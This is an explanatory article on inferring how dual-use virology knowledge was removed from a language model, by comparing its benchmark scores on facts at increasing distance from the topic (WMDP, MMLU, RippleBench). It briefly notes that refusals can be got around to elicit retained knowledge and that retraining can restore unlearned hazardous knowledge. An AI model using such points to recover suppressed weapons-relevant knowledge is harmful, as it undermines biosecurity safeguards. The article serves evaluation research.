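# Inferring how a topic was removed from a language model by testing what it knows nearby

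## The question, and the ways a topic can be removed

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. It gains nearly all of its factual knowledge during pretraining, the long first stage of training on a vast amount of text, much of it from the internet. It stores that knowledge in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Some developers try to keep one subject out of what a model knows, usually biology or chemistry that could help someone make a weapon.

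Suppose a tester asks a language model several hundred biology questions. It does no better than guessing on dangerous viruses, but it answers correctly on vaccines, immunology and cell biology. A model that learned that much biology from ordinary text would normally have learned some virology too, so the tester can reasonably suspect that somebody removed the virology. It is harder to tell how. The developer may have removed virology papers from the training data, or may have trained the model on all the data and then suppressed part of what it knew. The model fails the virology questions in both cases, but the two methods may affect its knowledge of related subjects differently, and those differences might show which method was used.

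The *target topic* is the subject the developer meant to remove from the model's knowledge. Here it is dual-use virology, which has both medical and hostile uses. The *knowledge gradient* is how the loss of knowledge changes as questions move away from that topic, from dangerous viruses to vaccines, then to cell biology, and eventually to unrelated subjects like law.

### Four routes to the same failure

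In *filtered pretraining*, the developer filters text on the target topic out of the data, then trains a model from scratch on the rest. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used a document filter, which drops whole documents. It picked out suspect documents with a list of key terms, and in one version of the pipeline a small classifier then decided which of those to discard. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used a token filter, which masks or replaces only the flagged words and word fragments and keeps the text around them.

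*Unlearning* starts from a finished model and trains it further until it loses the chosen knowledge, or at least stops showing it. The developer needs a forget set, which is text on the target topic, and a retain set, which is text whose subject matter should come through unharmed. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, adjusted the weights to minimise a sum of two losses:

L = L(forget) + α · L(retain)

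The forget loss pushes the network's internal activations on hazardous text towards those of a novice in the subject. The retain loss penalises any drift from the original activations on harmless text, and α is the weight on that penalty.

*Refusal training* teaches a model to decline requests on the topic. It is not designed to remove the model's knowledge of the topic, and a prompt that gets around the refusal can still elicit that knowledge.

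*Excision* begins during pretraining. The developer labels text on the target topic, trains the model so that what it learns from that text collects in one chosen part of the network, and then deletes that part. The best-known way to collect the knowledge in one place is gradient routing. Rathi and Radford point out that it should tolerate imperfect labels, since the model could in principle learn from the labelled examples to sort the unlabelled ones.

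Of the four methods, only filtered pretraining keeps the knowledge from entering the weights, and it does so only as well as the filter works. Excision lets the knowledge in, then deletes the part of the model that holds it. Refusal training leaves the knowledge in place. Researchers disagree about unlearning. Li and colleagues argued that their method did more than mask the knowledge, while Rathi and Radford hold that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a base model has it. Researchers often call unlearning and refusal training *suppression*, a term that doesn't specify how much of the knowledge remains.

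A commercial product can also fail on virology even though the model behind it knows the subject. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two products with identical weights. Fable, the public one, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos relaxes some of them for vetted users. Anthropic judges that Mythos could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to synthesise a known weapon, so a gap in Fable's answers is no evidence of a gap in the shared weights. Which questions are blocked can also change. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes rewriting a safety classifier's rules and retraining it to let through more benign biology. A tester who wants to learn about the weights has to rule out such a classifier before interpreting the pattern of failures.

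### Why an outsider would want to know

The method of removal affects how long the removal lasts. Anyone can download an open-weight model and train it further, and the developer can't recall the copies. Models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data resisted retraining on hazardous text for up to 10,000 steps, whereas earlier safeguards failed within several hundred steps or fewer. A milder form of the same problem arises when a company lets customers fine-tune a closed model. A regulator or customer told that a model "doesn't know" how to enhance a virus therefore has good reason to ask whether it never learned or has only stopped answering.

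Developers' own documents have so far been little help in working out how a topic was removed. O'Brien and colleagues noted in August 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned filtering their pretraining data for harmful content, but that none had given precise details of what they filtered, how they did it, how much they removed or how they checked the result. Stella Biderman, a co-author of that study, said of the companies in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025): "They are incredibly secretive, and don't really tell you anything." OpenAI is a partial exception because it named a topic. The same article quotes the model card for its 2025 open-weight model, in which the company wrote that it had filtered the data for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge.

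Anthropic published a much fuller account that same month. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) explained how they scored every pretraining document for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared several kinds of classifier, reported the threshold above which they discarded a document, and measured the effect of filtering by training pairs of models, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data. But they described an experiment, and did not connect the filter to any model that Anthropic had released.

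A year later, the two companies' system cards are no more informative about training data. For Claude Opus 5, released in July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) refers to "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification", and the September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 repeats the phrase. In the data section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI says that it processed the data partly to reduce personal information. In the longer *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which it drew up under the European Union's AI Act, OpenAI describes its text as "curated and filtered for quality and safety" and lists possible tools for dealing with illegal content, such as keyword rules and model-based classifiers. The summary names no hazardous scientific topic, gives no quantity of discarded text and reports no test of the filter.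 On biology, it is less specific than what OpenAI wrote about its open-weight model in 2025. Outsiders still have to infer how a topic was removed from the model's behaviour.

### A hypothesis in two parts

The natural starting hypothesis combines two claims. They need separate tests, because either could be true without the other.

One prediction is that suppression leaves a sharp hole, so scores should collapse on the target topic and recover on questions just outside it. Developers apply unlearning or refusal training after the model has learned biology as a whole, from cell membranes to epidemics. They target a single topic and, in the case of unlearning, use the retain set to preserve other knowledge.

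Filtering should also weaken a model's knowledge of nearby topics, because documents rarely keep to one topic. A paper on how an influenza strain adapts to a new host may also explain cell receptors, mutation and the immune response, and a filter that removes whole documents discards all of that. A model trained without virology documents therefore sees much less text about the topics closest to virology, slightly less about biology in general, and the same amount about contract law. Its loss of knowledge should shrink gradually as topics get further from virology.

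There are reasons to doubt both. Unlearning changes weights that many facts depend on, and the scientific papers in a forget set are full of ordinary biology, so it may well damage knowledge outside the target topic. Li and colleagues themselves warned that unlearning with a badly specified forget set would remove either too little or too much. Filtering may be quite precise. A token filter can keep the harmless sentences in a dangerous paper, and even a document filter may do little harm to facts that appear in thousands of other documents, as the basic facts about antibodies surely do.

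How much a tester can conclude depends on which of the claims is true. If suppression always leaves a sharp hole but filtering sometimes does too, a graded thinning of knowledge in neighbouring subjects would point to filtering, while a sharp hole could come from either. If filtering always thins the neighbouring subjects but unlearning sometimes does too, a sharp hole would point to suppression, and thinning could come from either. If both claims are false, the shape of the loss cannot identify the method by itself, though it might still shift the odds. Excision fits neither claim neatly, because the model does learn the topic, as it does before unlearning, but labels on the training text determine what is removed, as they do in filtering.

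### The two benchmarks

Most of the relevant measurements use two sets of exam questions. The first is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP. Li and colleagues built it with academics and technical consultants to measure hazardous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. An early version had 4,157 questions, and the published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668. The biology part, WMDP-Bio, has 1,273 questions with four options each, so blind guessing scores about 25%. The usual measure is plain accuracy, as in Inspect Evals' *WMDP*, a ready-made version of the test in a UK government collection.

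WMDP-Bio tests knowledge that is a precursor, neighbour or component of dangerous knowledge, because Li and colleagues did not want to publish the dangerous facts themselves. They divided biology into three levels of hazard. The lowest is general biology, such as the role of mitochondria, which should stay in the model. The highest is instructions for weapons. The questions come from the middle level, which includes expert virology and reverse genetics, the reconstruction of viruses from their genetic sequence. One question asks which viral vector carries genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells, which a gene therapist would need to know. A model that fails WMDP-Bio has therefore lost knowledge one step away from the real hazard, and in most of the studies this proxy knowledge is the target topic.

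To check whether the public questions were a good proxy for more sensitive knowledge, Li and colleagues also tested two models on 122 biology questions that they had withheld from publication as too sensitive. Both before and after unlearning, the models scored about as well on these as on the public questions. This supports the proxy, at least for one unlearning method and for knowledge that multiple-choice questions can test.

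A model can score well above 25% on multiple-choice questions without knowing any virology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, so they made two stricter subsets. One has the 868 questions left after removing those that three other models could answer from the options alone. The other has 1,076 questions, for which the tester gives the model one answer at a time and compares the probabilities it assigns to them.

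The second benchmark, MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), is a general exam. It also uses four-option questions and covers 57 subjects, from history and law to the sciences. Researchers use it to check that a removal has not damaged the rest of the model, but because some of its subjects are biological, it can also serve as a rough measure of distance from the removed topic. O'Brien and colleagues counted high-school and college biology as harmless knowledge worth keeping. They left virology and medical genetics out of that group because both overlap heavily with WMDP-Bio, and they treated the other 53 subjects as unrelated to biology.

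This lets a tester roughly order subjects by their distance from the target topic, with virology almost inside it, college biology some way off and everything else furthest away. The spacing is uneven because nobody designed MMLU for this purpose. The 53 "unrelated" subjects include anatomy and clinical knowledge, which Rathi and Radford count as medical in their own experiments. An average over all 53 could hide a real loss in either.

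## Choosing the facts to test and measuring their distance from the topic

MMLU's subjects are too coarse to show where a loss of knowledge starts and stops, so a tester needs questions written for the purpose. The tester has to decide which facts to ask about, and then how far each one is from the target topic.

### Four classes of fact

Suppose a developer wants a model to know nothing about rebuilding influenza viruses by reverse genetics. *Target questions* ask about the technique itself. *Prerequisite facts* are what a student must know to understand the technique, such as that cells read messenger RNA to make proteins. *Adjacent facts* fall outside the target topic but share its concepts or appear in the same documents. Two examples are that the drug oseltamivir blocks neuraminidase, an enzyme on the virus's surface, and that flu researchers often use ferrets because ferrets catch human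 strains. *Background facts* come from the wider field or from unrelated ones, such as what herd immunity means or what makes a contract binding.

Some facts fit two classes. Influenza A and B viruses carry their genes on eight separate pieces of RNA, and a reader must know this to follow the reverse genetics. But most texts that mention the eight pieces are about influenza virology, so a filter would probably discard many of them. For a test of how the developer removed the topic, it makes more sense to group this fact with the adjacent ones, because which documents contain a fact matters more than when a student would learn it.

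The classes of facts differ in how much an answer reveals about the method of removal. So many harmless documents explain protein synthesis, a prerequisite, that a narrow filter would hardly affect the model's knowledge of it, and a careful unlearning method may spare it too. A correct answer on a prerequisite is therefore consistent with every method and does little to distinguish them. A wrong answer is more informative because a narrow filter could hardly cause it by accident.

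A developer might remove a topic's prerequisites on purpose. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) describes an unlearning method that searches for chains of facts from which a model could work out the deleted fact, and then breaks them. Its evaluation counts the loss of a fact on one of these chains as success. To measure damage, it samples 30 other facts per target from within three steps in a knowledge graph (a network of entities joined by relations), excluding every fact on a chain. A tester who finds that a model has lost prerequisites should therefore ask whether those facts would help someone rebuild the target knowledge.

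Adjacent facts that share documents with the target topic are the most informative. A document filter that drops a long review of influenza research removes its explanation of oseltamivir as well as its material on reverse genetics. Unlearning starts from a model that has already learned both, so any harm to the oseltamivir fact depends on how the network stores it. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesise that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small subset of the training documents, which would explain why filtering works better on such knowledge than on toxicity. If they are right, filtering should do the most damage to a model's knowledge of rare adjacent facts, and a question about the use of ferrets in influenza research is more useful than one about what a vaccine is.

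Background facts serve as a control. A model that scores poorly on both vaccines and contract law may be weaker overall than the reference model, or the removal may have damaged it everywhere. Either way, the tester can't treat the poor vaccine score as a local effect.

### Keeping the classes apart

An adjacent question is useful only if the developer meant the model to keep the answer. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) set conditions for a set of adjacent questions, and their first is that no item may require information the developer set out to remove. They stress that no measurement on the model can establish this, because it depends on the intended scope of the removal. An outsider often doesn't know that scope. If the developer removed everything about influenza, the oseltamivir question belongs to the target topic, and a failure on it shows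 only that the removal worked.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) trained models on Wikipedia with biology as the topic to remove, and tested related knowledge on text from three neighbouring categories: medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. A weak filter dropped only the articles labelled as biology, while a strong filter also dropped the three neighbouring categories because they were the most likely to contain biology. The same test therefore measures spillover in the weakly filtered model but direct removal in the strongly filtered one. A tester who can't see the filter might mistake that direct removal for unusually wide spillover.

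The reference model also needs to know enough of the nearby facts before unlearning for a loss to be measurable. On four-option questions about adjacent biology, Ataee and Triantafillou found that Llama-3.1-8B scored 77.5% before unlearning and Zephyr-7B scored 52.5%. Guessing gives 25%, so Zephyr's score could fall only about half as far, and the same questions would be less sensitive to its losses.

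Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, give a practical method for writing adjacent questions. They took five keywords from each of 200 biology texts in a forget set and had a language model write a harmless question about each keyword, which gave 1,000 candidates. A second model then removed malformed questions and any that could be answered from the forget set. For instance, if the forget set defines COVID-19, a question asking for that definition must be removed, even if it is harmless. But keywords are only a rough guide to relatedness. In the paper's own example, the word "mix" in bomb-making instructions leads to a question about mixing ingredients in cooking.

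Ko and colleagues were looking for damage, so they also counted a question as a hole only if the original model answered it well and the unlearned model answered it badly. A diagnostic test must not copy this rule, because a tester who keeps only the questions that the unlearned model fails will find damage at every distance. The tester should fix the list of questions beforehand, using only the reference model to discard those that are too hard.

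The phrasing of questions can also mislead a tester. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025) reviews three ways that unlearning researchers choose neighbouring facts. If the model has to forget that the historian Benedetto Varchi was born in Florence, direct neighbours are facts about Florence, and indirect neighbours are facts about comparable people such as Petrarch. Syntactic neighbours are questions with the same sentence structure, whatever their subject, and the paper cites earlier work in which unlearning from question-and-answer pairs reduced performance on these the most. A tester should therefore use the same style of question at every distance, because otherwise a drop in performance near the target may reflect the wording.

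### Ways to measure distance

The oldest approach uses logic. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) studied methods that change a single fact in a model, such as the team Lionel Messi plays for. It represented each fact as a triple (e, r, o), meaning that entity e stands in relation r to object o. An edit replaces o, and its ripple effect is the set of other triples that must then change to keep the model's knowledge consistent. If Messi changes teams, his league and country of residence may change too, but his mother stays the same.

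RippleEdits, a benchmark by Cohen and colleagues, has six kinds of test. Three test whether the model infers the consequences of an edit by applying logical rules, by combining the new fact with facts about its object, or by combining it with facts about other people or things linked to its subject. One tests whether the edit carries over to other names for the same subject. The other two test whether the model keeps what should not change, namely other correct answers to the edited question and unrelated facts about the subject. Cohen and colleagues tested only facts within two steps of the edit, and wrote templates and logical rules by hand for 54 relations.

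Entailment is precise, but it suits this purpose poorly. It identifies facts that should change after an edit, but those facts often didn't change in the models tested. Average accuracy across the tests ranged from 38% to 66% for methods that altered the weights. Entailment also works poorly for biology, since no simple rule connects ferrets to reverse genetics. And because RippleEdits tests facts close to the edit, it can't measure how far damage spreads. Cohen and colleagues say they did not check whether, for example, changing the capital of France affects a model's answer about the population of Poland.

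*Path length* in a knowledge graph is the number of steps between entities, counted without the logical rules. In *GONE*, Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026) chose facts for the model to retain whose objects lay more than three steps from the object of the forgotten fact. To check whether these facts were also distant inside the model, they used cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers and equals 1 when they point the same way. The average similarity between retained and forgotten questions was still 0.55, and only 31% of pairs fell below 0.5.

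After unlearning, the average answer probability was 0.75 for the quarter of retained questions most similar to the forgotten ones and 0.85 for the least similar quarter. Dahal and colleagues conclude that unlearning harms answers more when their questions are closer to the forgotten ones inside the model. The comparison uses only probabilities measured after unlearning, so some of the gap may have existed before. Still, it is a good reason not to assume that facts three steps away in a graph are unaffected.

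*Embedding similarity* measures closeness in meaning. An embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers, and passages on similar subjects get similar lists. In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) tested how well embedding similarity predicts unlearning damage. They unlearned 100 sets of Wikipedia passages one at a time, then trained simple statistical models to predict the harm to other sets from features of the text alone. The strongest single predictor was the distance between the two sets' average embeddings, with greater distance predicting less harm.

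That distance explains only part of the damage. In Llama-3.1-8B, predictions from the average embeddings alone had a rank correlation with the actual damage of 0.35 to 0.60, depending on the unlearning method. Adding features such as text length and variety of vocabulary improved the predictions considerably for two of the three methods. Su and colleagues computed the embeddings with a small separate model, so an outsider can do the same for a closed product. They did not test any method of the kind they describe as working on a model's internal representations, which includes Li and colleagues' method.

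*Retrieval rank* is an article's position in a list that a search engine sorts by embedding similarity to the topic. This position serves as the article's distance from the topic. Every distance then has about the same number of articles, which simplifies the statistics. But the gap in meaning between ranks 10 and 20 may be tiny for one topic and large for another.

A tester with access to a model's weights can measure closeness inside that model. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) argues that the side effects of editing come mainly from correlations in a model's internal space, which may not match the relations people would draw. *ChainEdit* (2025) describes later work along these lines, including GradSim, a measure that compares the gradients of two facts, meaning the directions in which training on each would push the weights. For unlearning,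 *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) measured the distance between retained examples and the forget set in the model's representation space, and found that closer examples lost more.

Passages with similar meanings don't always rely on the same weights. Ataee and Triantafillou compared the weights that mattered most to a model's predictions on the forget text, on adjacent text and on generic text. In a test set drawn from a single fictional universe, the forget and adjacent passages were more alike in meaning than in any other set they used. Yet in Zephyr-7B the forget passages shared fewer of their most important weights with the adjacent passages than with generic English. On WMDP's biology and cybersecurity text, similarity in meaning and overlap in important weights agreed in both models they checked, which is encouraging for tests built around virology.

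*Co-occurrence* asks how often the documents that teach a fact also discuss the target topic. It can be written as a fraction:

share lost = (documents teaching the fact that the filter drops) / (all documents teaching the fact)

Suppose 200,000 training documents explain protein synthesis and the filter drops 2,000 of them, a share of 1%. If 400 documents explain why flu researchers use ferrets and the filter drops 300, the share is 75%. The number left also matters, because a model may still learn the ferret fact from the remaining 100. For a token filter, the tester would count only the masked passages, and both shares would probably be lower.

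Co-occurrence is the natural measure for a test of filtering, because filtering can weaken a fact only by removing text the model would have learned it from. Outsiders rarely have the training data, but they can run a plausible filter over a public collection of web pages and papers and count what it removes. Similarity is the better measure for a test of unlearning, preferably computed inside the tested model and otherwise with a separate embedding model. Path length and entailment are useful mainly for finding prerequisites.

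A tester who doesn't know how the topic was removed can score every question by both shared documents and closeness in meaning, then look for facts on which the two measures disagree. The ferret fact shares documents with influenza virology but is about an animal. Basic facts about the tobacco mosaic virus are closer to virology in meaning, but many of them come from texts on plant disease, which a filter for human pathogens would mostly keep. Filtering should therefore do more damage to the model's knowledge of the ferret fact, while unlearning should do more damage to its knowledge of the plant virus. None of these studies made this comparison. Suitable pairs may also be scarce, because texts that appear together are usually similar in meaning.

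### How RippleBench works

The largest ready-made set of questions arranged by distance is RippleBench. Rinberg, Bhalla and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, built it to measure the side effects of unlearning, and later revised it. It rests on three definitions. The *knowledge-delta* for a concept c is the difference in score between two models:

Δ(c) = U(θ, c) − U(θ′, c)

Here θ is the reference model, θ′ is the altered one, and U measures performance, such as the share of questions about c that a model answers correctly. A positive value means the altered model does worse.

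*Semantic distance*, d(c, c′), is any number from zero upwards that expresses how far concept c′ lies from the target c. It doesn't have to be symmetric: H3N2 may come third in a list of neighbours of influenza while influenza comes first in the list for H3N2. The *ripple effect* is the average knowledge-delta at each distance x:

R(x) = average of Δ(c′) over all concepts c′ for which d(c, c′) = x

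The paper's printed formula for this average gives a plain sum, but the surrounding text makes clear that an average is meant. A sum would make the damage look greater at distances with more concepts. The ripple curve plots R against x. Rinberg and colleagues wrote these definitions for model editing, but they also work for filtered pretraining if θ is a comparable model trained on unfiltered data.

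The construction starts from the questions in WMDP-Bio. A language model assigns each question a topic. For example, it labels a question about how anthrax toxin forms as *Bacillus anthracis*. Many questions share a topic, and this step yields 584 seed topics, including ricin, smallpox, gene drives and laboratory safety.

To find each seed's neighbours, Rinberg and colleagues downloaded the English Wikipedia in April 2025, computed an embedding of every page, and retrieved the 1,000 articles nearest to each seed. They first used an article's rank in that list as its distance from the seed. The revised version of the paper uses cosine similarity for its main results and also plots them by rank.

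Language models then extract a list of facts from each article and turn them into five multiple-choice questions with four options each. This produces 352,961 different questions, with about 2,600 to 2,750 at each rank. The correct answers are mostly B and C, which affects how a tester should interpret raw scores. Rinberg and colleagues used the set to compare eight unlearning methods, all of which also lowered accuracy on questions outside the target topic.

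### What lies at each distance

Their example of influenza B shows what the ranks contain. The right-hand column adds the four classes of fact.

| Rank | Examples of articles | Likely class of fact |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | Influenza A virus, H3N2 | Mostly target |
| 10–50 | Avian influenza, neuraminidase, viral pneumonia | Target and adjacent |
| 50–100 | Human metapneumovirus, enterovirus, rhinovirus | Adjacent |
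| 100–250 | Virus-like particle, positive-strand RNA virus | Adjacent and prerequisite |
| 250–500 | Immunoglobulin E, herd immunity, DNA sequencing | Background and prerequisite |
| 500 and above | Berkeley DB, lists of films | Background |

An article's rank corresponds only roughly to the classes. DNA sequencing is a prerequisite for rebuilding a virus from its sequence, but it ranks among the background articles because most of its Wikipedia article is about other things. Even an article at rank 5 contains harmless facts, such as the usual symptoms of flu. A tester who uses RippleBench for diagnosis would have to label the questions by class as well as by distance.

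Rinberg and colleagues checked their ranking with paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They divided the ranks into six bands, drew pairs of articles from different bands, and asked the workers which article in each pair was more closely related to the seed topic. When one article came from ranks 1 to 10 and the other was distant, workers agreed with the ranking 85% to 97% of the time. Agreement fell to chance when both articles were far from the seed, such as one from ranks 100 to 250 and one from ranks 500 to 1,000.

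Part of that failure may be because workers were unfamiliar with many of the distant topics, as Rinberg and colleagues report. The researchers had tried to limit this by keeping only questions that a language model rated easy, and by running a parallel test on 100 school-level topics such as photosynthesis and gravity. Both sets gave the same pattern. A virologist might do better on the outer ranks, but nobody has yet shown that those ranks carry reliable information.

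Other checks, on the biology set, went better. Workers matched an excerpt to the right article 85% of the time when choosing among four related topics. They answered 76% of the generated questions correctly with the extracted facts and 48% without, and neither figure changed much with distance. This stability matters because questions that became worse or harder with distance could distort any ripple curve. However, the checks covered only easy biology questions, so they are weaker evidence about the specialist ones.

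The results support a few broad distance bands, such as the closest ten articles, a middle range, and everything beyond it. They don't support treating rank 40 as closer than rank 60, or drawing conclusions from a small bump in a curve at rank 300. Even the order of the outer bands is based only on the embedding model.

### Where the distances go wrong

Some topics have names with several meanings. Agent Orange is a herbicide that the US military used in Vietnam, and also a punk band. Its nearest article in RippleBench is about an album, and others among the first seven cover blood oranges and the colour orange. A model could lose all it knows about chemical herbicides and still answer questions about these supposedly close topics correctly, which would make the removal look narrower than it was. Retrieval also sometimes fails for no obvious reason. The neighbours of aerosol science included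 an Indian dynasty and a list of academic databases. In their manual review, Rinberg and colleagues found such unexpected neighbours in fewer than 1% of cases, so a tester could remove the worst by reading the nearest neighbours of each seed.

Uneven density is harder to fix. Wikipedia has so many articles about influenza that the one at rank 400 may still be closely related to it. Rinberg and colleagues note that the list for the Hadza people of Tanzania may drift off the subject by rank 50. If a tester averages over many seeds, the band from rank 50 to 100 will mix articles closely related to well-covered topics with articles barely related to sparsely covered ones. Cosine similarity reduces this problem because it doesn't space the articles evenly. It also changes how a curve looks. Rank stretches out small differences near the target, so a drop that looks abrupt when plotted by rank can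 look gentler when plotted by similarity.

Neither scale can make up for what Wikipedia leaves out. A laboratory method that appears only in specialist papers has no article, so the test has no questions about it, although it may be the kind of rare adjacent fact that a filter damages most. The facts that Wikipedia does cover often appear on many other websites too. A test built entirely on Wikipedia may therefore underestimate the harm from filtering, so a tester should add questions from research papers and textbooks.

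The same article can also lie at several distances. An article on smallpox vaccination might be the fifth-closest to the seed *smallpox* and the six-hundredth-closest to *gene drive*, and it is counted at both distances. RippleBench has 2,727,494 entries at distances above zero, so each question appears nearly eight times on average. Rinberg and colleagues chose this approach for simplicity and mention that one could instead keep only the smallest distance.

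To infer how a topic was removed, it is better to count each article once, by its distance from the nearest seed topic, because a developer who removes dual-use biology removes all the seed topics together. If articles are counted repeatedly, at their distances from different seeds, those central to the removed topic also appear in the outer bands and add their losses to the results there. A sharp drop in knowledge at the topic's edge would then look gradual, and the tester might conclude that the topic was filtered out when it was unlearned.

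## Scoring the model and drawing the curve

To draw a ripple curve, the tester scores the model under examination and a reference model without the removal on each distance band. The reference model is needed because specialist questions about influenza are hard for any model, so scores would probably fall towards the target topic even if nobody had removed anything.

### Finding a reference model

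Researchers who study removal usually have a near-perfect reference model. For unlearning, it is the same model before the unlearning. For filtering, somebody has to train a second model. O'Brien and colleagues trained an unfiltered model with the same architecture as their filtered ones and on the same amount of text, repeating some documents in the filtered models' training to make up for what the filter took out. Any gap in biology scores then comes from the filter, apart from chance differences between training runs. The computing contract for all of the study's pretraining cost $476,000, even though the models were small. An outside examiner can't repeat a commercial model's training and has to choose among three substitutes.

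An *earlier release* from the same developer probably shares much of the tested model's data. But newer models are usually better overall, and the improvement can hide a loss. If a new release gained eight points across biology and the removal lowered scores on adjacent facts by eight points, the delta for that band would be zero. The developer may also have removed the topic from the earlier release, in which case both models have the same gap and the curve is flat.

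A *peer* is another developer's model with the same general ability, judged for example by its scores on subjects far from biology. Even models of similar size can differ widely in biology. O'Brien and colleagues tested six open models with 4 to 8 billion weights on the stricter, 868-question version of WMDP-Bio, and they scored between 52% and 65%. Their own unfiltered model scored 43%. An examiner who used the best of the six, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, as the reference would have found a "loss" of 21 points in a model from which nobody had removed anything. The unfiltered model had seen far less text than the others, so matching on general ability would close part of that gap, but not all of it, because developers mix their data differently. In the last stage of training, O'Brien and colleagues drew 23% of the text from one collection of academic papers. A developer who used fewer papers could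 get the same scores in law and history but a lower score in biology.

A tester can at least measure this error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test, which compares two samples from the same model, so any difference must be noise. A tester can do something equivalent here by drawing the ripple curve between two peers that both seem to have kept the topic. If such curves often slope by five points between background and adjacent facts, a five-point slope in the tested model means little.

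The third substitute is a *prediction*. The tester takes the model's scores on unrelated subjects, works out how they depend on a topic's difficulty and frequency in public text, and predicts what the model would have scored on biology without a removal. None of the studies discussed here tried this. The frequencies would come from someone else's text collection. If the developer gave extra weight to scientific papers, the model would have learned more biology than those frequencies suggest, so the prediction would be too low and would hide part of the loss. Estimates of difficulty usually come from other models' scores, which brings back the problem with peers.

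For most outsiders, several peers are the safest choice, because the spread in their results shows how uncertain the curve is. The tester can also subtract the background delta from the other deltas to allow for a difference in general ability. This correction is rough, since a stronger model's lead varies with the kind of question. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct led the unfiltered model by 21 points on the 868 multiple-choice questions, but by only 10 when O'Brien and colleagues scored the answers by their probability.

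### How the question format changes the score

A multiple-choice score reflects both knowledge and skill at guessing. One shortcut on WMDP-Bio is to pick the longest option. O'Brien and colleagues looked for others by giving three models the answer options without the questions. Llama 3.3 70B scored 55%, Llama 4 Scout 51% and OLMo 2 32B 50%. All three were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions, whereas three models guessing independently at random would all be right on about 20. Llama 3.3 had probably not memorised the benchmark, because its training data reportedly ends in December 2023, before WMDP came out.

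Dropping those 405 questions leaves the 868-question *robust subset*. The published figures imply that the three models would score between 27% and 34% on it if they saw only the answer options, so most of the shortcuts they could use are gone. Another model might still find cues that these three missed.

Shortcuts don't cancel when the tester subtracts one score from another. O'Brien and colleagues' strongly filtered model trailed the unfiltered one by 24 points on the 405 shortcut questions but by only 9 on the robust subset. This may be because recognising a plausible option takes some knowledge of biology, which the filtered model lacked. If shortcut questions are more common near the target than far from it, they can change the slope of the curve.

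The tester should therefore run the options-only test on every band. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), which studied legal exams, gives a way to tell a real clue in the options from a model's habit of choosing one position. The tester places the correct answer in each position in turn and adds up the accuracies. If the model ignores the content of the options, the sum is 1, because the rates at which it picks the positions must add up to 1. A sum well above 1 means the options contain clues to the correct answer.

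For their other subset, O'Brien and colleagues used a *cloze* test, which scores each answer separately by its probability, so the model can't compare options. Long answers have lower probabilities simply because they contain more words, so the score corrects for length:

score(answer) = log P(answer | question) / length of answer

The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. The researchers excluded 197 questions that make sense only when all the options are shown, such as those offering "Both A and C", which left 1,076.

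Cloze questions are harder. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 72% on the full multiple-choice set and 46% on the cloze subset, and the unfiltered model scored 53% and 36%. Because 36% is only 11 points above guessing, even a complete loss of the knowledge would give a delta of about 11. A cloze curve is therefore flatter, though it contains fewer guesses.

The two ways of scoring can lead to different conclusions about the same model. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) retrained unlearned models to see whether the knowledge came back. The models tended to recover the original accuracy on WMDP-Bio when scored by answer letter, but not when scored by the probability of the answer's text. The difference was clearest for one of the two unlearning methods. It is worth drawing the curve both ways and trusting only the features that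 appear in both.

Some failures come from the answer format rather than from missing biology knowledge. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), further training on a chemistry collection made two small models much less likely to answer with a letter, and they tended to begin a sentence instead. The total probability of the four letters fell from 0.60 to 0.14 in one model and from 0.86 to 0.12 in the other. Unlearning is also further training, so if scores drop by a similar amount in every band, the format may be the cause.

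Filtering could have a related effect if it discarded exam-style text. O'Brien and colleagues checked for this by training a filtered and an unfiltered model on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents. Both gained about two points on the robust subset, and the gap between them hardly changed.

Wrong options can distort the curve too. In *Position*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) replaced one wrong option in harmless questions with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the forget set. Accuracy fell almost to chance in two unlearned models, although the correct answer was still among the options. The original model generally did better than before, presumably because the new option was easy to rule out. Questions close to virology have more virus names among their wrong options, so an unlearned model may fail them even when it knows the answer. A cloze test avoids this because the model never sees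 the other options.

### Uneven answer letters

In RippleBench, the correct answer is A for 10.2% of the questions, B for 37.6%, C for 44.1% and D for 8.1%, so a model that always answers C scores 44% and one that always answers D scores 8%. This imbalance can affect the deltas if the two models guess in different ways, although Rinberg and colleagues say that it does not because both models get the same questions.

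Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest. If it guesses each letter L with probability g(L), and L is correct for a share p(L) of the questions, then

score = k + (1 − k) × [g(A)p(A) + g(B)p(B) + g(C)p(C) + g(D)p(D)]

For a model that guesses evenly, the bracketed term is 0.25 however the correct letters are distributed. In the invented cases below, the reference model knows 60% of the answers and guesses evenly on the rest, so it scores 70%.

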